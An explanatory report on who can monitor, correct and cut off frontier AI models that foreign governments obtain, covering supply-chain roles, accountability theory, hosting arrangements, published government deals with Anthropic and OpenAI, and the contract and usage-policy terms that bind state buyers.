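# Who Oversees a Frontier AI Model Bought by a Foreign Government

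## Which parties stand between the developer and the people affected?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Training one takes so much data, computing power and scarce expertise that only a few companies do it, so most governments that want one have to get it from a company in another country. The ministry, agency or armed force that obtains the model may make it available to its own officials or to the public. Oversight here means noticing misuse, fixing what goes wrong and, if necessary, cutting off access. In a purely domestic purchase, one state's courts and regulators have power over everyone involved. A foreign purchase spreads the parties over at least two legal systems and usually involves more than a buyer and a seller.

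### The parties, in order

Take an invented example. A labour ministry wants an assistant to help its caseworkers answer questions about unemployment benefit. It has no engineers to spare, so it hires a contractor. The contractor builds the assistant on a model that a foreign company trained, and rents that model through a large cloud company. A caseworker types in a question about a claimant, reads the answer, and decides whether the claimant gets paid. That makes six parties:

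- The developer trains the model and writes its usage policy, the published rules on what customers may not do with it.
- The host runs the model on its computers. Here that is the cloud company, but it can also be the developer or the state buyer.
- The integrator, here the contractor, builds the model into a product or service for the state buyer.
- The state buyer is the foreign ministry, agency or armed force that obtains the model, whether or not it pays. Here it is the labour ministry.
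- The end user types requests to the model. Here it is the caseworker; in other deployments it is a member of the public.
- The affected person is anyone whose rights or interests the model's output touches, whether or not they use it. The claimant may not know that there is a model at all.

The home government, the government of the country where the developer is based, is outside this chain. It handles no requests and signs no contract with the ministry. It does have power over the developer, most obviously through export control, which lets it require a licence before technology goes to foreign places or persons. It can also be more directly involved. When OpenAI (2025) announced OpenAI for Countries, a programme to build data centres abroad and supply customised versions of ChatGPT to other countries' citizens, it said it would do so "in coordination with the US government". The announcement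 contained no details of the coordination.

Other writers divide the chain differently. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, use developer, deployer, user and recipient, where the deployer is roughly the integrator. They point out that in the EU's AI Act, "provider" means the developer and "deployer" means the organisation that puts the system to use.

One firm can also hold several positions in the supply chain. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) extracted the relationships between about 9,700 organisations from more than 13,000 public documents, and found firms that were suppliers in one relationship and customers in another. They warn that public documents omit private deals. This is a serious gap for government contracts, many of which are secret, so any account of who supplies whom is likely to be partly inferred.

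The published contracts mostly create obligations only between parties that deal directly with each other. Under OpenAI's Business Terms, a customer may build an application on the company's models and offer it to end users, but the customer is responsible for everything those users do. The customer must also judge whether the models' output is accurate enough for its purpose, with human review where appropriate. xAI, which develops the Grok models, specifies in its terms that supplying a customer creates no direct contract between xAI and that customer's end users. These are standard terms, and a government may well negotiate different ones. But if the labour ministry's contracts follow the usual pattern, the caseworker has no agreement with the developer, and the claimant has no agreement with anyone except, in a loose sense, the ministry.

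### Seeing, correcting and withdrawing

Oversight of the model consists of the power to see what people do with it, the power to correct what goes wrong, and the power to withdraw access. A different party can hold each power.

Each power also requires both authority, which is the right to act under a law or a contract, and ability, which is having the information and technical means to do so. The labour ministry is surely entitled to know what its own caseworkers ask the assistant, but if the integrator keeps the logs, the ministry has to request them and then needs somebody who can read them. The developer may be entitled to suspend a customer who breaks the usage policy, yet never have seen any of that customer's requests. Conversely, an engineer at the cloud company might have the technical means to read the ministry's traffic but no right to do so. Reading it would be a security breach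 and should not count as oversight.

Correction is the most complicated of the three, because there are several things to correct. Usually only the developer can retrain the model. The integrator can rewrite the instructions its software sends with each question, and the ministry can rewrite the guidance the assistant draws its answers from. None of these changes helps a claimant whom the ministry has already wrongly refused. Only the ministry, or a court or tribunal above it, can reverse that decision.

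Reed and colleagues, drawing on the legal scholars Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor, argue that accountability makes sense only where the same party has knowledge and control at the same time. That test is hard to meet when knowledge is divided among several parties. Developers know their models' limitations and typical failures, but not how customers will use them. The firms that adapt a model work closest to where harm occurs, but often have less technical skill than the developer. Users understand their own purpose best, but may never hear about a weakness that someone further up the chain has already found.

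### What each handover loses

Every link in the chain is a delegation, in which one party (the principal) gives another (the agent) a task to do on its behalf. Representative government also works this way, with voters delegating to legislators, legislators to a cabinet, and ministers to civil servants. Strøm (2000), in *Delegation and Accountability in Parliamentary Democracies*, analysed such relationships with agency theory, which deals with agents who know more than their principals. The principal may pick the wrong agent because it cannot judge the candidates beforehand (adverse selection), or the agent may not do what the principal wanted once it has the job (moral hazard). Strøm thought parliamentary systems might deal well with adverse selection but less reliably with moral hazard.

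A ministry that buys a model faces both problems. It can test the model before signing, but the model may change afterwards. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) note in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* that suppliers regularly update their models and that customers may lack the means to reassess them.

The comparison with government also fails because a minister can give a civil servant orders, while the ministry cannot order the developer to do anything that is not in a contract, and may not even have a contract with the developer. Cobbe and colleagues describe the dependence as lopsided, since a customer's whole application may rest on one supplier that has many other customers. Suppliers use this position to reserve the right to change or cancel the service at will. So the ministry is formally the principal, but its agent may have the stronger bargaining position.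 A large state buyer can presumably bargain harder than a small company can, but it is difficult to tell from outside how much harder.

Information also gets lost along the chain. A firm generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those firms deal with, but may know nothing about parties further along. Cobbe and colleagues call this limit the firm's "accountability horizon". System prompts, the standing instructions that software adds to a user's question before the model processes it, are one example. *Position is Power* (2025) points out that each organisation in the chain can add its own system prompt but cannot see the others. The ministry could therefore approve every line of the integrator's system prompt and still not know all the instructions that shaped the model's answer.

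Commercial secrecy is one reason a warning may never reach the user. Reed and colleagues give two others. A supplier may not realise that it has created a risk, or the risk may arise only when somebody combines two suppliers' components and they interact. Better disclosure would help with secrecy but do little about risks from these interactions.

### The problem of many hands

When something goes wrong in such a chain, no single party is accountable for the whole outcome, because all of them contributed to it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the "problem of many hands". In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, Thompson (1980) argued that so many officials contribute to a modern state's decisions that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. The usual responses were to blame whoever was at the top of the hierarchy or to blame the group collectively, but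 Thompson thought both distort what responsibility means. He preferred to ask whether each official's conduct was a cause of the outcome, and whether the official acted in ignorance or under compulsion.

That test is stricter than it sounds, because Thompson does not accept every excuse. In a later work, *Designing Responsibility* (2017), he rejects "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have", because if that excuse worked for one person it would work for all the others, and nobody would be responsible. A developer uses the same excuse when it reasons that the ministry would otherwise have bought from a competitor. Ignorance excuses people only when it is neither deliberate nor negligent, so they remain responsible if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable. A government may have excellent confidentiality reasons to ask for zero data retention, an arrangement under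 which the developer does not store the customer's requests and answers. But a developer who agrees to this still cannot claim to have been surprised by a predictable kind of misuse.

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum extended the problem of many hands to computer systems, which teams build partly from other people's components. Cobbe and colleagues add that the people involved now often belong to separate organisations, each of which keeps running its own part after the sale. According to *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), reusing components makes it prohibitively difficult for an outside body to work out on its own who is responsible for what.

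A wrongly refused claimant needs the logs to find out who did what, and even a perfect theory of shared blame would not give her those. Her difficulty is more basic than the question Braham and van Hees (2009) address in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, which is whether responsibility for joint action can be divided among individuals in principle. They argue, perhaps rightly, that philosophers' methods have led them to conclude too quickly that joint action leaves a shortfall in individual responsibility.

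Thompson's own remedy is to name particular people in advance as overseers, who would monitor the structure and change it or recommend changes, so that everyone knows whom to blame if they fail. Overseers need to be independent and well informed, and he concedes that these requirements are in tension. In the labour ministry's case, the developer knows the most about the model but has a commercial interest in the sale, while an outside auditor without that interest starts out knowing very little.

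### Five ways to deliver a model

How much ability each party has depends heavily on whose computers run the model.

In the simplest arrangement, the developer hosts the model itself, so every request goes to computers it controls. It can run a misuse classifier (software that scans requests or answers for signs of forbidden use), replace the model with a better version, or close the account. The contract determines how much data the developer keeps and reads.

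When a model runs on a third party's cloud, those abilities move to the cloud company. Amazon Web Services (AWS), for instance, offers many developers' models through its Bedrock service. According to AWS's *Data retention*, customers who want to use the Claude Fable 5 models, developed by Anthropic, must normally let AWS keep their requests and the models' answers for up to 30 days and review them if necessary. Anthropic sets this condition, but AWS does the reviewing and Anthropic does not receive the text.

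Hosting the model in a cloud inside the buyer's country matters for the law and for the secrecy of the data, but it does not determine who controls the machines. A local firm could own a data centre in the ministry's capital while foreign engineers administer it remotely, in which case the power to switch off the model would still lie abroad. OpenAI says its in-country data centres support a country's data sovereignty, which is narrower than control over the model.

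In an air-gapped deployment, the model runs on computers with no connection to outside networks. Armed forces and intelligence agencies have the clearest reasons to want this. This isolation means the developer sees nothing unless somebody inside passes it on. The developer can correct the model only by supplying a new version, which the state buyer must agree to install. The developer may keep all its contractual rights, including the right to end the licence, but unless it built an expiry into the software, it can only ask the buyer to stop using the model.

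Finally, there are open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A ministry that runs one on its own machines needs no account that the developer could suspend, and the developer may never learn that the ministry is using it. The ministry can also modify the model if it has the staff. Cloud companies rent out open-weight models too, and can monitor their use, but may choose to monitor them less than closed models. For example, under its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* rules, AWS keeps flagged traffic for OpenAI's closed models but not for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models.

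### One request, from question to decision

The labour ministry uses a third party's cloud. We can model what happens to a single question there on a real system, of which the UK government has published an unusually full description. *GOV.UK Chat*, an official record published by the Government Digital Service in October 2025, describes a chatbot that answers questions from the guidance on the government's website and runs on Anthropic's Claude in AWS's cloud. The record dates from a trial with at most 2,000 users. *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the team was opening the chatbot to everyone with the GOV.UK app. The British government built the chatbot itself, whereas the labour ministry has an integrator do that work.

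A claimant has lost one of her two part-time jobs. The caseworker asks the assistant whether she can draw partial benefit while keeping the other.

1. The integrator's software looks for personal data. GOV.UK Chat rejects any question that contains something shaped like an email address, a phone number or a card number. The software then stores the question in a database.
2. The model sorts the question by type, so that a greeting, a request for advice and a question about the rules each get a suitable kind of response.
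3. The software searches an index of the ministry's guidance for passages close in meaning to the question. The British index held around 100,000 web pages, cut into roughly 700,000 pieces.
4. The software sends the question, the passages and the integrator's system prompt to the cloud company's computers, where the developer's model writes an answer. Depending on the model and the contract, the cloud company may keep a copy.
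5. A language model checks the draft for tone, quality and unsuitable advice. If the draft passes, the caseworker sees it with links to the guidance behind it.
6. The caseworker decides, and the ministry sends the claimant a letter.

The software also keeps the question and the answer. The British team stores them for 12 months, and its own authorised members can read them. In the invented case, the database belongs to the integrator.

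Suppose the ministry raised the earnings limit for partial benefit last week. GOV.UK's publishing system automatically sends every new or changed page to the chatbot's index, but this integrator refreshes its copy only once a month. The assistant finds the old page and summarises it accurately. The draft passes the check because its tone and quality are fine. The caseworker, who has forty other files open, refuses the claim without clicking the link.

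Nobody has broken the usage policy, so a misuse classifier would have nothing to flag. The developer's model followed the software's instructions. The ministry published the new rule on time, and the integrator kept to a refresh schedule that the ministry had accepted. The caseworker and whoever approved the schedule could both have checked. The integrator's log contains the outdated passage, but the integrator has no reason to look at it until somebody complains, and the claimant, who has good reason to complain, does not know that the log exists.

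## Which foreign governments use frontier models, and on what known terms?

The labour ministry is invented, but since early 2025 many real governments have made deals with foreign developers. Most of the well-documented deals are with two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI. The documents behind these deals differ a lot in what they prove. A press announcement is one party's description of the deal, usually a flattering one. A memorandum of understanding is a signed statement of intent to cooperate and usually has no legal force. A contract is legally binding, but few contracts for frontier models are public.

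There is more public information about foreign governments' use of frontier models in public services and cyber defence than in other areas. Much of what outsiders know about military use came from journalists, including some details of Project Nimbus (the Israeli government's cloud contract with Google and Amazon) and an Israeli unit's use of Microsoft's Azure cloud.

### Britain: from a memorandum to a service

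Britain's arrangements are the best documented. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025). The two parties agreed to explore how advanced AI tools could improve people's access to government information and services online. Anthropic also agreed to continue its research with the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models. The memorandum is voluntary, has no legal force and leaves future purchasing decisions open.

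The memorandum never mentions Claude, but when Anthropic announced it, the company said the collaboration focused on what Claude could do for people using British public services. Anyone who read only the announcement might have thought the government had already chosen a product.

Eleven months later, on 27 January 2026, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology selected Anthropic to help build and pilot an assistant on GOV.UK, the government's website, as AI News (2026) reported. The first users would be job seekers. Anthropic said the assistant would give career advice, help people find training, direct them to the right service and remember earlier conversations, though users could control what it remembered or opt out. According to FutureScot, use would be optional and the pilot would probably begin later in 2026. The department calls its procedure "Scan, Pilot, Scale", which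 means testing a tool on a limited group before offering it widely. As of early December 2026, neither party seems to have announced a launch. Anthropic's announcement gave no price, host or conditions for ending the arrangement.

Anthropic's engineers are working alongside civil servants so that the government can eventually maintain the system on its own. Civil servants could take over the system prompt, the links to other services, the logs and the rest of the software around the model, but not Claude itself, because Anthropic does not release the model's parameters. Even if the government no longer needs Anthropic's engineers, it will still need Anthropic's model and a host willing to run it.

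GOV.UK Chat, which civil servants built themselves, is a separate product and gives some idea of what independent maintenance involves. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes two public pilots, in which more than 10,000 people asked about 26,000 questions. Subject experts and automated tools scored the answers, and accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest test to 90%. The team counted 508 attempts to trick the chatbot into an inappropriate or harmful answer and reported that its safeguards stopped all of them. (Such a count can only include the attempts that somebody noticed.)

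The team also designed the software to accept new models, and it regularly reviews its choice of model. It tested open-source models before settling on the present one. The team wrote in March 2026 that it was "now" using Claude on Amazon's Bedrock, which suggests that earlier versions ran on something else. A state buyer that can measure the quality of answers and switch models is in a much stronger position than the invented labour ministry. I don't expect many ministries could do the same.

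### Rwanda and Iceland

Rwanda's agreement reaches further into government than Britain's, and outsiders know less about it. In February 2026, the Rwandan government and Anthropic signed a three-year memorandum on health, education and the public sector. Anthropic (2026) said developer teams across government institutions would get Claude, the programming tool Claude Code, training, and credits for using the model in their own software. The memorandum also incorporated an education agreement from late 2025, which included 2,000 Claude Pro subscriptions for educators, AI literacy training for public servants, and a Claude-based "learning companion" for students in eight African countries.

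Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation described the same three areas in *Government of Rwanda and Anthropic strengthen partnership to advance AI* but did not give the number of subscriptions. Neither party's announcement includes the text of the memorandum, the price, or the name of the model's host. Critics have objected that no outsider reviewed the agreement. Claude Pro is Anthropic's own subscription service, so the educators' requests presumably go to computers that Anthropic controls, but the government developers could be using a cloud company.

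The health part is the vaguest. Anthropic will support the health ministry's plan to eliminate cervical cancer and its work to reduce malaria and maternal deaths, but neither party specified what Claude would do. Drafting a leaflet about screening needs much less oversight than helping a nurse decide whom to screen. The developer teams' work is similarly hard to assess. They will act as the government's own integrators, building products that may not exist yet, so nobody can yet say who will use those products or be affected by them.

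In Iceland, Anthropic and the Ministry of Education and Children launched a national pilot that gives teachers access to Claude for preparing lessons and supporting students' learning. Anthropic mentioned the pilot in one sentence of its GOV.UK announcement, without giving the host, duration or terms. The teachers are the end users, and their pupils are affected people.

### The Australian memorandum, clause by clause

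Australia's agreement is public but supplies no model, the reverse of Rwanda's. The Australian Government (2026) published its memorandum with Anthropic on 1 April 2026, the day the industry minister, Tim Ayres, and Amodei signed it. It has five short numbered sections and a closing statement about its legal status. A ministry that relied on a foreign model would want a way to monitor use, a duty to report incidents, notice of changes to the model, and terms for exit. The memorandum contains none of these, although some clauses are similar.

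Clause 2.1 comes closest to monitoring. It covers technical exchanges with safety institutions, including Australia's AI Safety Institute, to build a shared understanding of what frontier models can do and what risks they pose. These exchanges concern models in general, so they would not show a department what its staff had asked Claude. Clause 3.1 draws on data about real use from Anthropic's Economic Index, which the company compiles from anonymised conversations with Claude. But the data is meant for studying productivity and jobs in industries such as agriculture and healthcare, and anonymised statistics would be of little help in finding a particular official who misused the model.

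The memorandum has no provision for incident reporting. The parties could discuss a problem in the exchanges under clause 2.1, but the memorandum does not define an incident, set a deadline for reporting one or name a contact.

Only clause 5.3 concerns how the models should behave. It lists possible cooperation with the Australian Public Service, including "ensuring Anthropic models reflect democratic values". The clause does not specify how this would be tested or who would judge it. Anthropic also would not have to warn the government before altering or retiring a model.

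The memorandum has no end date and no termination clause. Either side can stop without one, because the document is "not intended to have legal effect" and commits neither party to any future arrangement. That is fine for a series of meetings, but if a benefits office depended on the model, somebody would have to settle how much notice the office got, what happened to its data and how it would answer claimants in the meantime.

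The other clauses cover shared values, research, energy, data centres, start-ups and skills. Some of the firmest wording is in clause 3.3, under which Anthropic "will align" its Australian operations with the government's published expectations for data centres. Clause 1.3 also commits Anthropic to upholding Australia's laws and values, but links this to keeping public acceptance of its investment.

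The four missing terms would naturally belong in a contract to supply Claude, and the memorandum allows for separate arrangements on particular projects, so their absence is not really a drafting failure. The memorandum also gives Anthropic no advantage in government purchasing. The British memorandum with Anthropic lacks the same four terms. Outsiders run into difficulty later, when a government starts using a model and the memorandum is still the only document they can read.

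A memorandum can also be less firm than its announcement suggests. Anthropic (2026) said it would share its findings on model capabilities and risks with Australia and take part in joint safety and security evaluations. Clause 2.1 of the memorandum lists only "technical exchanges and collaborations", without stating who must do what. Anthropic may well do what it announced, since it reports similar arrangements with safety institutes in the United States, Britain and Japan, but Australia would have no legal remedy under the memorandum if it did not.

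### ChatGPT for citizens, schools and civil servants

OpenAI initially aimed for ten national or regional projects under OpenAI for Countries, and expected partner countries to invest in Stargate, its data-centre project, in return. The agreements since then have varied widely, and some involve no data centre.

Malta's arrangement is among the simplest. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) and the Maltese government announced that citizens who completed an AI literacy course would get a free year of ChatGPT Plus, the paid version of the chatbot. The University of Malta developed the course, and a public body, the Malta Digital Innovation Authority, distributes the subscriptions. GovInsider's *Malta first in the world to roll out free premium AI access* reports that the offer covers residents aged 14 and over, who can choose Microsoft 365 Copilot instead. Emerging Europe's *Sovereign by subscription*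 reports that Malta's deputy prime minister signed a contract, so the agreement is probably binding, but its text does not appear to be public. The same article puts the number of eligible residents at roughly 574,000, which seems to be the whole population, so the true figure must be lower if children under 14 cannot take part.

The Maltese government has little direct involvement with the model. Residents who get the subscription presumably use ordinary ChatGPT accounts under OpenAI's own terms. Nothing in the announcement gives the government access to logs or the ability to change the system prompt. This protects residents from officials who might want to read their conversations, but it also leaves the government with no obvious way to notice if ChatGPT is giving people bad advice, for example about Maltese tax law.

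The evidence for the Gulf is weaker. The Miami Herald, citing *Fortune*, listed free ChatGPT Plus for every citizen of the United Arab Emirates, paired with a one-gigawatt Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi. But OpenAI called its agreement with Malta the first in the world to give ChatGPT Plus to all citizens, which suggests the Emirates did not already have the same arrangement. The subscription claim therefore needs better evidence. The same list includes Estonia, where secondary school students and teachers received ChatGPT Edu, a version for education. OpenAI also works with Greece's education system.

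Japan's arrangement looks more like the labour ministry's. In October 2025, OpenAI and Japan's Digital Agency announced that the agency would offer government employees Gennai, a tool that runs on OpenAI's technology (OpenAI, 2025). Because employees get the tool from the agency rather than directly from OpenAI, the agency could set rules for Gennai and perhaps keep its own records, depending on how it built the tool and where the model runs.

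Chile joined OpenAI for Countries on 17 November 2026. Its science ministry leads the partnership, which is meant to support AI adoption in public administration, train civil servants and help start-ups. *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the memorandum is non-binding, sets no investment and leaves the details for later, so it is too early to call this a deployment. OpenAI disclosed that the partnership is supported by a US Commerce Department programme to promote American AI exports, in which OpenAI is an "anchor partner". The US government can therefore be promoting a sale while also having the power to restrict exports.

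Governments often deal with several developers at once. Five months after its memorandum with Anthropic, Britain published a similar one with OpenAI, the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025). A government with more than one supplier can leave any of them more easily if its software also works with the others.

### Models for cyber defence

In 2026 many American allies gained access to models with unusually strong cybersecurity skills. A water company can use such a model to find and fix a flaw in its software, but an attacker could use it to find the same flaw. OpenAI therefore limits access to organisations it has vetted, through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which has a separate version for governments. Both versions are part of Daybreak, its wider cyber-defence initiative. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026),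 one tier uses the company's mainline models for common defensive work, and a more restricted tier offers specialised models for sensitive tasks. By September 2026 OpenAI had approved about 2,000 organisations and workspaces.

South Korea and Japan joined OpenAI's government programme in May 2026, after the United States and Canada. Asia Business Daily's *Korea Becomes Third Country Globally to Join OpenAI GTAC* reported that the Korean science ministry had secured access to OpenAI's latest models. DigitalToday, covering OpenAI's press briefing in Seoul, reported that Korean institutions still had to go through an authorisation process before they could use the models. The Korea Internet & Security Agency handles the practical work.

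At the briefing, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, described some of the commercial terms. Customers pay according to how much text the models process, at prices they negotiate individually. OpenAI can keep processed data inside South Korea, and for some customers it retains no data. Kwon also said that members always get the latest models and are not tied to a particular one. This helps against attackers whose tools keep improving, but an agency that carefully tests one model may soon be using another.

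By July, OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) listed Trusted Access partnerships with Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, France, Germany, Poland, the Netherlands and EU institutions such as ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

A government that wants such a model still depends on the developer to grant access. Anthropic runs a comparable programme, Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations early access to its Mythos model. In May 2026, South Korea was seeking a place, but no Korean company or institution had one. The European Commission was also waiting. *OpenAI is offering Europe access to its cybersecurity AI model* (Tolomia, 2026) reported on 11 May that OpenAI had offered the EU its GPT-5.5-Cyber model, while Anthropic had no access agreement with the bloc. Three weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU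 Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) cited unnamed people who said Anthropic would let ENISA into Glasswing.

Unlike most of the civilian deals, OpenAI's cyber programme has published contract terms. OpenAI's *Mohon Trusted Access for Cyber*, a Malay-language version of the application form with the legal text in English, contains both the general terms and the extra ones for governments:

- A government may use the models only for authorised defensive work that supports an approved mission, a government environment or protected infrastructure. Offensive operations, phishing, sabotage and the theft of data are all forbidden.
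- Contractors may use the access only for that approved work. Nobody may resell it or build it into a product for customers.
- The customer is responsible for everything done with its approved accounts. It must tell OpenAI immediately if it knows of, or reasonably suspects, unauthorised use.
- OpenAI may take any action it considers necessary for safety or security "in its sole discretion", including suspending or ending access without a refund.
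- The customer must cover third parties' claims against OpenAI that arise from misuse, unless it is a government body that the law forbids to accept this.

Unlike the Australian memorandum, these terms cover incident reporting and exit, but mostly for OpenAI's benefit. The customer must report misuse to OpenAI, while the terms do not require OpenAI to report problems to the customer. They also contain no notice period before a suspension and no procedure for changing the model. OpenAI's general services agreement, or a government's own signed agreement with OpenAI, might fill these gaps. Whether any of the allied governments obtained better terms is not public.

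Ukraine joined OpenAI's Daybreak program in September 2026. OpenAI said it would work with the Ministry of Digital Transformation to give the government access for defending civilian infrastructure. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Ukraine partner on 'Daybreak' program to protect power grids*, reports that the planned uses include responding to incidents, sorting threats and checking code for flaws, and that more than $1 billion was pledged to support the initiative. The pledge is probably the global commitment OpenAI announced three weeks earlier, which starts with the United States, so Ukraine's share is unknown. The restriction to civilian infrastructure may be hard to apply in wartime, because homes, hospitals and army bases can all depend on the same power grid.

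By November the programme was in heavy use. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that NATO's core institutions, which get access through the alliance's Communications and Information Agency, have used up to 300 billion tokens a month, counting both requests and answers. (A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.) The figure is a poor measure of results, because software that rereads the same code many times uses tokens quickly. But it shows why oversight is difficult, since no team of people could read more than a tiny fraction of that traffic.

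The evidence of results is better for European agencies. *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens* (Zorz, 2026) reports that ENISA used OpenAI models to find four vulnerabilities in software that EU institutions use, and all four now have fixes. ENISA and CERT-EU, the EU institutions' own incident-response team, also reviewed 27 software projects. The projects' maintainers assessed 88 possible flaws and confirmed 95% of them as real. The reviewers used several companies' models, so these results cannot be attributed to OpenAI's alone. In Poland, the national response team used OpenAI models to help find six vulnerabilities in the operating system of MikroTik's network equipment. Its researchers directed the work and checked the findings on real systems. After MikroTik released fixes, the researchers confirmed that the fixes stopped the attacks they had seen.

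### The deployments side by side

"Not stated" below means that the parties' announcements do not give the information, and "inferred" marks a conclusion from the type of product.

| Deal and latest known state | Supplied | End users | Host | Binding? | Text public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, GOV.UK Chat: open to app users | Claude | The public | AWS | Supply terms not stated | Memorandum only |
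| UK, job-seeker assistant: no launch announced | Claude, engineers' help | Job seekers | Not stated | Memorandum no; later terms not stated | Memorandum only |
| Rwanda: three years from February 2026 | Claude, Claude Code, training | Educators, government developers | Anthropic for Claude Pro (inferred) | Not stated | Apparently not |
| Iceland: pilot launched | Claude | Teachers | Not stated | Not stated | Apparently not |
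| Australia: signed April 2026 | Research cooperation and usage data, no model | None yet | None | No | Yes |
| Malta: first phase began May 2026 | ChatGPT Plus for a year | Residents aged 14 and over | OpenAI (inferred) | Reportedly a contract | Apparently not |
| Japan, Gennai: announced October 2025 | OpenAI models | Government employees | Not stated | Not stated | Apparently not |
| Chile: signed November 2026 | Training and start-up support, details to follow | Civil servants, start-ups | Not stated | No | Apparently not |
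| Allied states and EU bodies, cyber access: in use | OpenAI's cyber models | Approved defenders | OpenAI or AWS, under the standard terms | Standard terms yes; negotiated terms unknown | Standard terms only |
| Ukraine, cyber access: in use | Daybreak | Civilian cyber defenders | Not stated | Not stated | Standard terms only |
| NATO, cyber access: in use | OpenAI's cyber models | NATO's core institutions | Not stated | Not stated | Standard terms only |

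## What limits do usage policies and contracts place on a state buyer?

Anthropic and OpenAI publish their standard terms, which show roughly what a foreign ministry gets without negotiating. Anthropic's terms for US federal agencies are also public and give some idea of how much a powerful buyer can improve on the standard terms.

### From web page to contract

A usage policy binds a customer only once the customer accepts a contract that refers to it. Clause D.2 of Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* lists the usage policy among the documents "incorporated by reference into these Terms", so breaking the policy is a breach of contract. Clause D.5 makes the customer "responsible for all activity under its account". Clause I.3 lets Anthropic suspend access if it "reasonably believes or determines" that the customer or any of its users is breaking the rules, so Anthropic does not have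 to prove a violation first.

OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 is similar. The customer "will not, and will not permit End Users to" use the services in ways that violate the law or OpenAI's policies, and OpenAI may suspend a customer that does.

Suppose a caseworker in the invented labour ministry starts pasting claimants' social media posts into the assistant every week and asking which claimants seem to be working on the side. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits tracking people without their consent by monitoring what they do online, so this is a violation unless the claimants agreed to it when they applied. The policy applies to her as well as to Anthropic's direct customers, because it covers the end users of any product built on Claude, including those supplied through a cloud company or a reseller.

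But the caseworker has no contract with Anthropic. The integrator holds the account, so the integrator is in breach, and the obvious sanction is to suspend the integrator. Several hundred caseworkers would then lose the assistant because of one colleague. Under OpenAI's agreement, OpenAI first asks the customer to suspend the offending end user's account, and does so itself only if the customer is slow. That helps when each official has a ChatGPT account, but a caseworker who uses the model through an integrator's software may not have one.

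Selling through a cloud company can further weaken a developer's control over how its model is used. Anthropic's (2024) terms for customers of Google's cloud required them only to make "reasonable efforts" to ensure that their own end users complied. Anthropic received figures on how much the customer used the model, but not the text of the requests.

Anthropic's standard terms also let it suspend a customer who has not misused the model, if serving that customer becomes materially more expensive or if a supplier cuts Anthropic off. Anthropic accepts no liability for the consequences of a suspension. It can also end the contract without giving a reason, on 30 days' notice. OpenAI's termination clause covers only insolvency and serious breaches that the other party fails to fix within 30 days.

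The reseller Carahsoft publishes an undated version of Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* for US federal agencies. It keeps the usage policy but changes many of the other terms.

| | Anthropic's standard terms | Anthropic's terms for US federal agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Suspension on reasonable belief | Suspension or termination on notice, within federal contract law |
| Other grounds for suspension, apart from unpaid bills | Threat to the service, legal prohibition, materially higher costs, loss of a supplier | Threat to the service |
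| Ending the contract without a breach by the customer | 30 days' notice, or at once if the law prohibits the service | Only if the reseller stops paying or its own agreement ends |
| Service during a dispute | No duty to continue | Anthropic "will continue performing" |
| Changes to the usage policy | Take effect after 30 days | Wait until the current order ends, unless the agency buys more or the law requires the change |
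| Promises about the model | Supplied "as is" | Will work as its model card (the developer's published description) indicates, and security will not materially decrease |
| Third parties' claims after misuse | Customer defends Anthropic and pays | Does not apply to agencies that federal law forbids to accept this |

The federal version is not entirely consistent, because one clause lets Anthropic cut off an agency immediately for a breach, while another obliges it to keep serving the agency until any dispute is over. An agency accused of misuse would surely rely on the second clause. Even so, the agency is in a far better position than a foreign ministry on standard terms, which could lose access before it had a chance to contest the decision.

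Disputes would also be heard somewhere inconvenient. Anthropic's standard terms provide for arbitration in Dublin under Irish law for customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and Britain. Disputes with all other customers are heard in San Francisco under Californian law, and this would apply to Rwanda if it accepted those terms. Suing a foreign state is also difficult in itself. Some foreign governments may have negotiated terms closer to the federal version, but none has published them.

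### Rules about what states do

Most of a usage policy concerns things that no ministry would put in a tender, such as fraud and malware. Some of it, however, covers ordinary government work. Anthropic's current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms. It contains several bans that matter mainly to states:

- Police and prosecutors may not use Claude to "make or suggest decisions", including decisions about whom to investigate, arrest or release.
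- Nobody may use it for facial recognition, predictive policing or battlefield management.
- Nobody may use it to pick out content for a government to censor.
- Nobody may use it to design weapons or to develop or run software for aiming and firing them.

These bans apply to uses, not types of customer. Anthropic allows police forces and courts to use Claude for legal research, and an army could presumably use it for payroll, translation or ordering spare parts. Still, Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump’s America*, citing the news site Semafor, reported that Anthropic's surveillance rules were annoying the Trump administration and that law enforcement agencies felt stifled by them.

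For civilian ministries, the more important part is a set of requirements for high-risk uses, including "determining eligibility for, or the amount of, government benefits". A qualified person with the power to change Claude's recommendation must meaningfully review it before anyone acts on it. The ministry must also tell the claimant clearly that AI was involved. Review is unnecessary when the decision is entirely in the claimant's favour, so a ministry could let Claude approve claims automatically but not refuse them.

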